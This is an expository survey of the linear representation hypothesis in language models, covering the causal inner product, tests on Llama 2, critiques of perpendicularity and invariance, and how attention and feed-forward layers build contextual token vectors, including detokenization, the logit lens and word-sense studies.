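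### Park, Choe and Veitch's account

In the toy model we chose the concept directions ourselves, but for a real model we first have to define the concept. Park and colleagues use output words to define a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same. Pairs like *man*/*woman* and *king*/*queen* specify the concept male⇒female. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Male⇒female and English⇒French are causally separable because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't be switched to both French and Russian at once.

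Let $\lambda$ be the final token vector, after the last rescaling, and $\gamma(y)$ the unembedding vector of the word $y$. The softmax divides every word's score by the same total, so the total cancels when we compare two words:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid \lambda)}{P(\text{king} \mid \lambda)} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha \, \lambda \cdot \bar{\gamma}_W$$

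The last step assumes that the offset claim holds for the unembedding matrix, so that the difference within every gender pair is a positive multiple $\alpha$ of one vector $\bar{\gamma}_W$. We can then use that vector as a probe for every pair, to determine from any final token vector whether the model gives the feminine or the masculine word a higher probability.

The writing vector, $\bar{\lambda}_W$, comes from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". It is the direction of the difference between two final token vectors that disagree about gender but agree about every concept separable from it. Park and colleagues prove that it satisfies

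$$\bar{\lambda}_W \cdot \bar{\gamma}_W > 0, \qquad \bar{\lambda}_W \cdot \bar{\gamma}_Z = 0$$

for every separable concept $Z$. These are the conditions that $g$ met with the two probes in the toy model. Put $\lambda + c\bar{\lambda}_W$ into the equation for the log-odds, and the gender odds rise steadily with $c$ while the odds for French against English don't move. That is their theorem about steering.

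Pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find, so it would help to calculate the writing vector from the reading vector. Ordinary geometry can't do this, and training gives no reason to trust it. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final token vector by the inverse transpose $A^{-\top}$, the dot products between unembedding and final token vectors stay the same, and so do the predictions, but the angles among the unembedding vectors change. Since training depends only on the predictions, it can't determine whether the gender and language directions are perpendicular.

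Park and colleagues therefore choose a different inner product, $\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top M v$, so that separable concepts *are* perpendicular. They call it a causal inner product. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, they prove that multiplying by $M$ turns each reading vector into the matching writing vector, up to its length. To find $M$, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its values on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. They then use

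$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$$

the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Their assumptions actually leave one free number per dimension. They set all of these to one and say that they have no principle for the choice.

The toy model shows the formula at work. Give *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* the unembedding vectors $(-1, -0.5)$, $(1, -2)$, $(-1, 2)$ and $(1, 0.5)$. Both gender differences are $(2, -1.5)$, which is $2w$. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

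$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying the inverse by $w = (1, -0.75)$ gives $(1, 0)$, which is $g$. Adding $g$ to a final token vector raises the score of *queen* over *king* by 2 and doesn't affect the score of *king* over *man*. Adding $w$ instead would lower *king* against *man* by about 1.9.

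We can also keep the same dot product and change the coordinates. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the causal inner product as a change of coordinates that puts token vectors and unembedding vectors into one shared space without changing the model's output. In the toy model, the new coordinates of a token vector are its gender and royalty readings. *King* becomes $(-1, 2)$, and the reading and writing vectors for gender both become $(1, 0)$.

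### The test on Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested the account on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. They used 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capitals, translation between languages and gender. They included only words that are single tokens. This ruled out *princess*, which the tokenizer splits into *prin* and *cess*, and left 11 pairs for gender.

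For each concept, they estimated the direction from all but one of the word pairs, projected the remaining pair's difference onto it using the causal inner product, and repeated this for every pair. They compared these projections with those of 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the held-out pairs lined up with the direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as *bus* and *seats*. This failure is reassuring, because it is hard to see what single change would turn a bus into its seats and also turn other things into their parts.

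Directions built from word pairs also worked as probes on real text. The French⇒Spanish direction separated the final token vectors of French Wikipedia passages from those of Spanish ones, although it was built without any Wikipedia text. As the theory predicts, the gender direction did not separate the two languages.

The steering experiments added increasing multiples of the gender writing vector in contexts where the model predicted *king*. Before steering, the top candidate after "Long live the" was *king*. It became *Queen* at a strength of 0.1 and *queen* at 0.2. At 0.4, the top five candidates were *queen*, *Queen*, *lady*, *woman* and *women*. The odds of *King* relative to *king* hardly changed.

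This steering experiment is weaker evidence about context than it looks, because the vector is added after the last layer, where only the unembedding follows. By the log-odds equation, adding $\alpha\bar{\lambda}_W$ changes the log-odds of *queen* over *king* by $\alpha\,\bar{\lambda}_W \cdot (\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}))$, which doesn't depend on the context. So the experiment largely repeats the test of the unembedding vectors, and doesn't show what adding a gender vector halfway through the model would do.

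The method is also limited to concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, object that truthfulness has no such pair, and that one pair can stand for several concepts. *King* and *queen* differ in gender, but they are also different chess pieces and playing cards. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the group that proposed the method, drops the need for a contrast and gives features such as "is an animal" their own vectors. It tests more than 900 related concepts in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.

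### Perpendicular by default

Park and colleagues also checked whether separable concepts are perpendicular under their inner product, and most of the 27 nearly were. The exceptions mostly made sense. The verb concepts overlapped with each other, as did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with the language pairs that involve English or German, perhaps because German capitalises all its nouns.

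Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that we should expect near-perpendicular directions whether or not the model has learned the concepts. Using the inverse covariance amounts to whitening the vectors, which means stretching and squeezing the space until the vocabulary spreads equally in every direction. If a vocabulary had no more words than the space has dimensions, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and any categories built from them would show the predicted geometry. Real vocabularies are larger, but random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are still nearly perpendicular.

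They reran the follow-up paper's analysis with categories that shouldn't fit the reported pattern. Words for joy came out nearly perpendicular to words for sadness, when they would be expected to point the opposite way. The pattern also appeared for made-up categories, such as one containing *toaster*, *penguin*, *jelly*, *cactus* and *submarine*, and for categories built from an untrained unembedding matrix of random numbers. A reader of the article's online version also questioned the original plots, because the words shown had helped define the axes and so would land on the expected side whatever they meant.

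The objection undermines perpendicularity as evidence, but I don't see how it could explain the held-out pairs. If whitening had made all the unembedding vectors perpendicular, the difference between *queen* and *king* would also be perpendicular to the difference between *woman* and *man*, since the pairs share no words, and the held-out test would have failed. In Llama 2 it succeeded for 26 concepts. Similarly, in the steering result, the increase in *queen* relative to *king* is informative, but two unrelated directions would by default keep *King* roughly as stable relative to *king*.

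### The theory is about the last layer, the evidence mostly isn't

Park, Choe and Veitch's proofs all start from the softmax, so, like Jiang and colleagues' theory, they apply only to the vector passed to the unembedding. Park, Choe and Veitch say that they don't address the middle layers. But as Lee and colleagues point out, experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Probes and steering for sentiment work best there and less well towards the last layer. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering for refusal, sycophancy, truthfulness and other behaviours worked best at layer 15. Several of the clearest cases of non-linear structure, however, come from the last layer.

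Nobody has a good explanation for this yet, and Lee and colleagues list it as an open problem. One possibility is that the final vector mainly holds information needed to predict the next word. After "The nurse picked up the", the next word hardly depends on the nurse's gender, so the final vector may not encode it, even if a middle layer's vector did. That would explain why concepts fade towards the end, but not the non-linear shapes.

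Lee and colleagues show that the offset, probe and steering claims can be connected at any layer without the softmax. If $v$ is the concept's direction, adding $\alpha v$ to a token vector raises its dot product with $v$ by $\alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$. This guarantees much less than Park and colleagues' theorem for the last layer, which also guarantees that other concepts stay unchanged. In the toy model, adding $g$ raises the dot product with $g$, but so does adding royalty, and that dot product misclassified *king* even before anything was added. No one has proved a counterpart to the theorem for the middle layers.

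### All concepts or some, present or used

In a 2024 essay that Lee and colleagues build on, Lewis Smith distinguished a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which *all* the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, in which *some* are. A single counterexample would refute the strong version, and the usual candidate is days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample wasn't one of the "some". Most papers that cite the hypothesis to justify a method rely on the weak version.

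A direction that encodes one concept may be useless for another, even when both have the same name, so evidence for one doesn't carry over to the other. Park and colleagues define gender as the difference between *king* and *queen* as the next word. Anthropic's researchers found a gender-bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to text like "I asked the nurse a question, and".

A small change in how a concept is defined can determine whether a linear probe finds it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on a small model that had learned to play the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy, which showed that the model represented the board linearly. The researchers had first tried probes for whether the piece was black or white. Those reached only 62 to 75%, which looked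 like evidence against a linear representation.

A concept can be present in a vector without the model using it. A successful probe shows that information about the concept can be decoded from the vector, but not that any later layer uses that information. At the last layer this distinction nearly disappears, because the unembedding is a set of linear readouts, and anything they can't detect has no effect on the output. In the middle layers, only interventions on the running model can show whether it uses the concept.

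A failed probe does not show that a concept is absent. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), cited by Lee and colleagues, found that a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

### What a testable claim has to state

Lee and colleagues propose that every claim of linear representation should name four things: the model, the layer, the concept and the data. They count a concept as present only if a linear function of the token vector predicts its value with an average error below a stated tolerance, and as used by the model only if a stated intervention on the vector produces the corresponding change in the output. "Llama 2 represents gender linearly" is too vague to be proved wrong. A claim specific enough to be proved wrong is "At the output of layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, a linear probe on the occupation word predicts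 the gender given earlier in the sentence with 95% accuracy on this set of sentences." Each result then covers very little, and each new model has to be tested again.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, think that even this leaves something out. A claim should also state which changes of coordinates would leave it intact, because otherwise it might describe the coordinates rather than the model. If every token vector $h$ becomes $Ah$, a step between two words becomes $Av$, but a probe has to become $A^{-\top}w$ to keep giving the same readings. Both are lists of $d$ numbers, and programs store them identically, but they are different kinds of object. Common measurements differ in how much change they can survive:

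| Change of coordinates | What survives | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating, reflecting or shifting the space | Lengths, distances, the size of a steering vector | Values of single coordinates |
| The same, plus scaling everything by one factor | Angles and cosines between directions | Lengths, the size of a steering vector |
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Whether two steps are parallel, the dimension of a subspace | Angles and cosines |

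The offset claim is therefore more robust than the cosines that researchers usually report to support it. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) give a related reason in *All or None*. They consider two models that assign identical probabilities to every next token. If the models have equal widths, and the final token vectors and the unembedding differences each span the whole space in both models, an invertible linear map connects the two spaces. Parallel steps in one model are then parallel in the other, but angles can differ. Without those conditions, the match may hold only within part of the space, and a parallelogram in one model can be distorted in the other. Separately trained models never agree exactly on every probability, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

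A claim about a direction should also hold under any change to the vectors that leaves the model's output the same, and which changes do so depends on the architecture. We can rotate the whole residual stream without affecting the output. Rotation preserves cosines but changes individual coordinates, so a claim about a single coordinate fails this test. Inside attention, the model compares positions through dot products between vectors called queries and keys. In the standard design, multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves those dot products, and therefore the model's behavior, unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two keys. Yao and colleagues conclude that this cosine isn't a property of what the model computes.

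Yao and colleagues' criticism applies to careful work too. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a difference of means to find a direction connected with a model's refusal of harmful requests. When they added the direction to the token vectors, the effect depended on its length. When they removed it by projection, only the line it lies on mattered. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues argue that they support two separate claims, which the paper reports as one. They make a similar point about studies that train a probe and then steer with its weights, the step that removed most of the royalty from "king". Steering this way can be legitimate if the researchers state the geometry they are assuming.

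Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular set of numbers, so the angles between its vectors are facts about that model. They add that anyone who claims more must show that the same angles reappear when the model is retrained from a different random start, and that researchers rarely check this.

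## How attention and feed-forward layers add context to a token's vector

A mole can be a burrowing animal, a spy, a dark spot on the skin or a unit of quantity in chemistry. If the tokenizer keeps *mole* whole, the model looks up the same token embedding for all of them. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) cites a theory by Arora and colleagues in which a word's static vector is roughly a weighted average of one vector per sense:

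$$v_{\text{mole}} \approx \sum_s p_s\, v_{\text{mole},s}$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of the word's occurrences with sense $s$. A transformer's token embedding is plausibly a similar blend, dominated by the common senses. The layers then have to amplify the sense that fits the context. In "The gardener trapped the mole" and "The dermatologist examined the mole", all the useful evidence comes before "mole", so the causal mask lets the model use it.

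The embedding already carries a lot of meaning, though. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 token embeddings of RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, into 200 clusters. They set aside 74 clusters, mostly symbols, word fragments and variants of single words, and listed 67 whose tokens were clearly related in meaning. One contained *mother*, *father* and *dad*, another contained *women*, *woman* and *female*, and another contained occupations such as *journalist* and *lawyer*.

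### One attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side, 12 in each layer of GPT-2 small. At every position $j$, a head multiplies the rescaled token vector $x_j$ by three matrices learned in training, which gives a query, a key and a value:

$$q_j = W_Q x_j, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one:

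$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

The number $d_h$ is the length of each query, 64 in GPT-2 small, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with it. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum

$$\sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, W_O v_j$$

where $W_O$ expands each value back to the full width of the model. The outputs of all the heads together make up $a_i$, which the model adds to the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine how much position $i$ takes from each position, and the values determine what it takes.

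In GPT-2 small, each attention head reduces a token's vector of 768 numbers to a value of 64, so one head can pass on only part of what the vector contains. Information about gender can move from a name to an occupation word only if some head's value matrix, $W_V$, preserves it. Together, $W_V$ and the output matrix, $W_O$, can also map one direction to another, so a head may write gender at the occupation along a different direction from the one that carries it at the name. A gender direction estimated from names therefore may not fit occupations.

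Take "Maria is a doctor", and reduce the token vectors to two coordinates, gender (with feminine positive) and medicine. All the numbers in this example are invented. Before the layer runs, the vector at *doctor* is $(0, 3)$, strongly medical and neutral for gender. Suppose that the query at *doctor* scores 0.85 with the key at *Maria*, 0 with the key at the start token (a marker that many models place before the text), and far below zero with every other key. The softmax turns this into a weight of 0.7 for *Maria*, 0.3 for the start token and next to nothing for the rest. If the head's outputs are $(2, 0)$ for *Maria* and $(0, 0)$ for the start token, the new vector is

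$$(0, 3) + 0.7 \times (2, 0) + 0.3 \times (0, 0) = (1.4, 3)$$

The vector at *doctor* now encodes feminine gender as well as a medical meaning. The start token received 30% of the weight but contributed nothing. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so when it has little information to pass on, the weight has to go to a position that has little effect on the output. A large attention weight therefore doesn't prove that a token influenced the result.

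If *Mario* replaced *Maria*, the head might add $(-2, 0)$, giving $(-1.4, 3)$. Researchers have to measure, in each model, how far a real name shifts a real occupation's vector along a gender direction.

### One feed-forward layer

The output of the feed-forward part is a sum over neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small:

$$f_i = \sum_n \sigma(r_n \cdot h_i + b_n)\, u_n$$

Here $h_i$ is the token vector after attention, $r_n$ is the vector neuron $n$ uses to read it, $b_n$ is a constant, and $u_n$ is the vector the neuron writes. The function $\sigma$ suppresses negative inputs. Its simplest version is $\max(0, \cdot)$, but many models use smoother ones such as GELU.

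Suppose one neuron computes $\max(0, \text{gender} + \text{medicine} - 4)$. Before attention, the sum for *doctor* is $0 + 3 - 4 = -1$, so the neuron outputs 0. After attention, the sum is $1.4 + 3 - 4 = 0.4$, so the neuron adds 0.4 times its writing vector to the token's vector. The writing vector can point in a direction that the token's vector hadn't used before. If we make that direction a third coordinate, "woman who is a doctor", the token's vector becomes $(1.4, 3, 0.4)$.

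The neuron outputs zero for *doctor* without a name, at $(0, 3)$, for an equally feminine word unrelated to medicine, at $(1.4, 0)$, and at $(0, 0)$. A linear function could not produce this pattern, because its values at $(0, 0)$ and $(1.4, 3)$ would have to add up to the same total as its values at $(0, 3)$ and $(1.4, 0)$. The neuron's totals are 0.4 and 0. The bend at zero allows the layer to respond to a combination, but it also makes the outcome depend on small differences in attention. If *Maria* had received a weight of only 0.5, the sum would have been zero and the neuron would have added nothing.

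Beckmann and Queloz point out that such thresholds also help with superposition, because a neuron with a high enough threshold is not activated by weak interference between overlapping directions.

In some models, such as GPT-J (2021), each layer's feed-forward part receives the vector as it was before that layer's attention (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*). In such a model, the neuron would still receive $(0, 3)$, and only a neuron in the next layer could respond to *Maria* and *doctor* together.

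### Later words can't change earlier vectors

In "the doctor said she", as in the earlier sentences about the nurse, the pronoun can't affect the noun's vector because it comes after the noun. The causal mask sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, so those positions get a weight of exactly zero in every head and layer. Information from *she* can't reach *doctor* through *said* either, because *said* also comes before *she*.

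The model can connect *doctor* and *she* at *she*, where the query can match the key at *doctor*, or at any later position. If the text mentions the doctor again, the second *doctor* starts from the same token embedding but can attend to *she*. Similarly, new text in a long conversation can reverse a vector's projection onto a direction only at positions after it.

In models without a causal mask, later words can change an earlier token's vector. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, gave RoBERTa sentences one word at a time and recorded how a single token's vector changed with each addition. They used garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", in which a late word forces the reader to reinterpret the beginning. The vectors shifted around the point where that late word was added, and a classifier could identify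 garden-path sentences from these shifts, even using only the first word's vector.

### Joining the pieces of a word

Besides choosing between a word's senses, attention has the more basic role of combining the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split. No single embedding represents such a word, so the model has to assemble its meaning at the last piece, the only one that can attend to all the others. Researchers call this detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study of a model with neurons that responded to *Libertarian*, which the tokenizer had split into *Libert* and *arian*.

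Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the contributions of attention and feed-forward layers. They took English words that are normally a single token in Llama 2 7B and split them into pieces, for example *poor* into *po* and *or*. If the model reassembles the word, the vector at the last piece should resemble the intact word's vector, so they measured the cosine similarity between the two in the second-to-last layer.

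This cosine predicts the model's behaviour well. Among the fifth of split words with the highest cosines, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth. For example, the model handles the split *ad* and *vanced* well, continuing with words like *technology*. After *advance* and *d*, it predicts *raft*, as if the *d* had started a new word.

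Busigin and Pinter paired words that the model reassembled well with words that it didn't. In one pair, *poor* succeeded with a cosine of 0.91 and *error*, split into *err* and *or*, failed with 0.48. Both words end in the piece *or*, so any difference between the runs has to come from the earlier piece, through attention. Using a technique called activation patching, they copied the output of one component at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the vector moved towards *poor*. Copying the second layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap on average. A comparable swap closed only 6% in ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the model has nothing to reassemble.

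Other pairs, such as *folder* and *food*, shared the first piece, *fo*. For these pairs, swapping the attention output closed 1% of the gap, and swapping the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the identity of the earlier piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the piece already there. The three most important heads wrote vectors whose cosine with the intact word's embedding averaged 0.053, which is small but clearly above the 0.016 typical of random vectors in a space of this width.

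The details of the feed-forward step are less certain. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) concluded that the feed-forward layers retrieve a vector for the whole word from a kind of internal dictionary. Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled the feed-forward output up from zero, saw the cosine rise smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, and took this as evidence against a discrete lookup. But gradually scaling a retrieved vector would also have a gradual effect. The two accounts may also be closer than they seem, since *From Tokens to Words* describes a soft dictionary that combines several vectors into one word.

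Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families, always within the first 6 to 30% of the layers. The depth depended on how a model encodes position. Models that build relative position into the attention calculation needed one to five layers, while those that add a learned position vector at the start, like GPT-2, needed five to ten.

The method excludes words that the tokenizer always splits, because they have no single-token version to compare against. One example is *princess*, which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into *prin* and *cess*. Because *princess* has no embedding of its own, any gender information missing from the embeddings of *prin* and *cess* has to come from these early layers.

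### Reading a middle layer through the unembedding

The logit lens, named in a 2020 post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, is the simplest way to inspect a token's vector partway through the model. It treats the vector as if it were the final one, rescaling it, multiplying it by the unembedding, and listing the tokens with the highest scores. Geva and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. At the last token of *Iron Man*, after layer 40, the highest-scoring tokens included *Marvel*, *Ultron*, *Avenger*, *comics* and *Stark*.

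This works only to the extent that middle layers use directions the unembedding also uses. In the small models that Oskin trained, most of what the middle layers added was close to perpendicular to the final scores. A concept can therefore be present in a middle layer without showing up in the list. Geva and colleagues call the method an approximation, especially in early layers. The tuned lens, from 2023, first uses a learned linear map to convert each layer's vector into the form the last layer uses. This improves the readings where the plain version is unreliable, but the learned map may supply some of the answer itself.

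Newer methods don't rely on the vocabulary, so they can pick out directions that don't resemble any word's unembedding vector. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes work from 2025 with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained to predict the output of part of the model from its input, using only a few active directions at a time. Researchers can draw a graph of how these directions influence one another. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, directions for capitals and states are active, then one for Texas, which raises the score of *Austin*. However, the graph describes a trained substitute for part of the model. Beckmann and Queloz list known faults of the related sparse autoencoders, including directions that fail to generalise beyond the training data and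 others that reflect statistical accidents.

### What the layers add to a name

Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to follow facts about a person or thing through the layers. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J about 1,200 unfinished statements each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model correctly continues with *Apple*.

For each subject, Geva and colleagues collected the less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it. They then took the 50 highest-scoring tokens at the subject's last position and measured what share were on the list. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's token embeddings scored only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the associated words become readable only after the layers have run. Some of the increase could be because the logit lens works better in later layers. Geva and colleagues think this can't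 explain the whole increase, because the share keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is already good.

To find out which part of the model adds this information, they set the outputs at the subject's last position to zero for ten consecutive layers. Removing the early feed-forward outputs lowered the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. Later attention layers may have made up for part of the loss, since the intervention removed attention from only ten of the 48 layers. The smaller drop therefore does not necessarily contradict the importance of early attention for joining word pieces.

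The enriched vector at the subject contains far more information than is needed to complete the prompt, and the correct answer ranked around 1,000th in it on average. The answer becomes the top candidate when attention moves information from the subject to the last position. In 68% of the prompts, applying the unembedding to the output of at least one attention layer at the last position ranked the model's final answer first, compared with 31% for feed-forward layers. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.

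A common summary of such findings is that attention moves information between positions and feed-forward layers add new information. Grindrod repeats this generalisation but notes an exception in Geva and colleagues' results. In 30% of successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the parameters of at least one attention head already linked the subject to the answer, so attention can supply facts too.

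Geva and colleagues didn't test gender, but models probably handle it the same way as a person's profession or nationality. If so, the gender of a famous person with an ambiguous first name, such as Hilary Mantel, would become available at the last token of the surname. The first name's vector can't contain it, because the surname comes later.

### How far context moves a vector

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) is the standard early study of how much context changes a word's vector. Ethayarajh ran sentences through GPT-2 small, BERT and ELMo (an older network that isn't a transformer) and recorded the vector for each occurrence of a word. A word's self-similarity at a layer is the average cosine similarity between its vectors in different sentences, which would be 1 if context had no effect.

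The raw value is misleading because token vectors tend to share a large component, which crowds them into a narrow cone. This crowding is called anisotropy. In GPT-2, the average cosine between randomly chosen words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost one in the last layer. For example, the vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions after we subtract the shared part, $(10, 0)$.

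Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average cosine between random words at the same layer. A self-similarity of 0.95 means little contextual change if random words average zero, but if they average 0.99, two occurrences of the same word are less alike than two random words. The corrected self-similarity fell from layer to layer in all three models and was close to zero in the last layer of GPT-2.

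Words like *the*, *of* and *to* had some of the lowest self-similarities, although they hardly have separate senses in the way that *mole* does. Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of a word's contexts affects its vectors more than its number of meanings does. The models therefore do more than assign one vector to each sense, and *doctor* should get a slightly different vector in every sentence, whether or not the sentence contains anything about gender.

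He also measured how well one fixed vector could represent all of a word's occurrences. He took the share of variance in the occurrences' vectors that their first principal component explains, then subtracted the same share for random words. The difference averaged under 5% in every layer of every model. Before the subtraction, the average share was about 30% in most layers of GPT-2.

This often-quoted result calls for some caution. If vectors of equal length have an average cosine of 0.6, a single direction must account for at least 60% of their summed squared lengths, twice the reported 30%. Either the vectors differed greatly in length or the calculation first subtracted the average vector, as principal component analysis normally does. If the average was subtracted, the measure describes only how the occurrences vary around it and omits the average itself, which a fixed vector would supply.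 The self-similarity scores don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that context changes the vectors a great deal.

Ethayarajh's follow-up test suggests that part of a word's representation stays stable across contexts. He took the first principal component of each word's vectors across contexts, used it as a static vector, and tested it on the analogy questions of Mikolov and colleagues. Accuracy was 24% with vectors from BERT's first layer, compared with 19% for GloVe. With GPT-2, it was 5% for the first layer and 2% for the last.

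Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, summarise later studies of this crowding, or anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few extreme coordinates can dominate cosine similarity, which fits the outliers that Elhage and colleagues saw in the residual stream. Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) reported that anisotropy in decoder-only models peaks in the middle layers, whereas Ethayarajh saw it rise towards the final layers of GPT-2. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2025) traced the crowding in the middle layers to extremely large values in the residual stream. A correction measured at one layer or in one model therefore shouldn't be reused for another.

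### Word senses by layer, and the turn to the next word

Older studies found that word senses separate in early layers. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) followed a single learned direction on which the word *left* scores highly. At layer 0, the top-scoring examples mixed several senses of *left*. By layer 2 most of them concerned leaving, and by layer 4 all of them did. The same direction can therefore respond to a word's spelling at one layer and to one of its meanings a few layers later. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders distinguish senses better from around the sixth layer, and better in attention outputs than in feed-forward outputs or the residual stream. The advantage in attention outputs is what one would expect if attention brings in the context that distinguishes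 the senses.

Scott and colleagues tested more recent models with about 250 ambiguous words, each in two sentences. They measured the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine, between the two vectors of the same word:

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

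The figures are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models, and they cover words with unrelated meanings, such as *bank*. Words with related meanings, such as *mouse* for the animal and the computer device, gave nearly the same pattern. In all three models the vectors are furthest apart in the middle layers and then move partly back together, although the difference is small in Llama. Scott and colleagues didn't correct for anisotropy. They argue that crowding in the middle layers would make distances there look smaller, so the true peak may be higher. They also cite a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues that did correct for it and found a similar rise and fall in the Llama and Qwen families.

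It's less clear how much of this distance is due to the different senses. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared *cat* in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In Llama, the distances were between 0.11 and 0.22, far smaller than for the ambiguous words. But these two sentences contain the same words, while the sentences for *bank* have little in common. A better control would be an unambiguous word in two unrelated sentences, since Ethayarajh found that the vectors for *the* and *of* also vary a lot. Another problem is that the causal mask blocks context from later words. In one published example, "The bank of the river was muddy", only *The* comes before *bank*, so the vector for *bank* can't yet represent a riverbank.

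The next-token predictions grew more different even as the vectors moved closer together. Scott and colleagues compared the predictions at each layer through the logit lens, using a measure of difference that is zero for identical predictions. In GPT-2, the difference averaged 2.1 in early layers, 10.7 in middle layers and 16.5 in late layers. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so part of this rise may come from the method, but at the last layer it gives the model's actual predictions.

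Two vectors can have a high cosine and still produce different predictions. For example, $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98. Suppose that, in the unembedding, the first coordinate adds the same amount to every token's score. The softmax cancels anything that all the scores share, so only the second coordinate affects the prediction, and there the two vectors have opposite values. This is a simple way the difference could arise, though Scott and colleagues don't show that it happens in their models.

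They also swapped the vectors of the two contexts at each layer. After swaps in late layers, about 95% of the model's top ten predictions matched the context the vector came from. This is limited evidence, because after the last layer the prediction depends only on the vector at that position, so swapping the vector there necessarily swaps the prediction. Swaps in the middle layers are more informative, because many layers remain, and these can still attend to the unchanged earlier words. For the words with unrelated meanings, 66 to 79% of the top ten predictions still matched the context the vector came from.

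Researchers often describe the later layers as shifting a token's vector from representing the current word to predicting the next one. Training gives a reason to expect this shift, since the loss depends on the final vector only through the next-token prediction. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for input and output, so the embedding of *doctor* would tend to give *doctor* a high score as the next word unless the layers changed it. Busigin and Pinter measured one layer before the end because earlier work had found that the last layer reshapes the vector for prediction. The evidence for a general shift is still mostly indirect, and these results don't suggest that it happens at a single layer.

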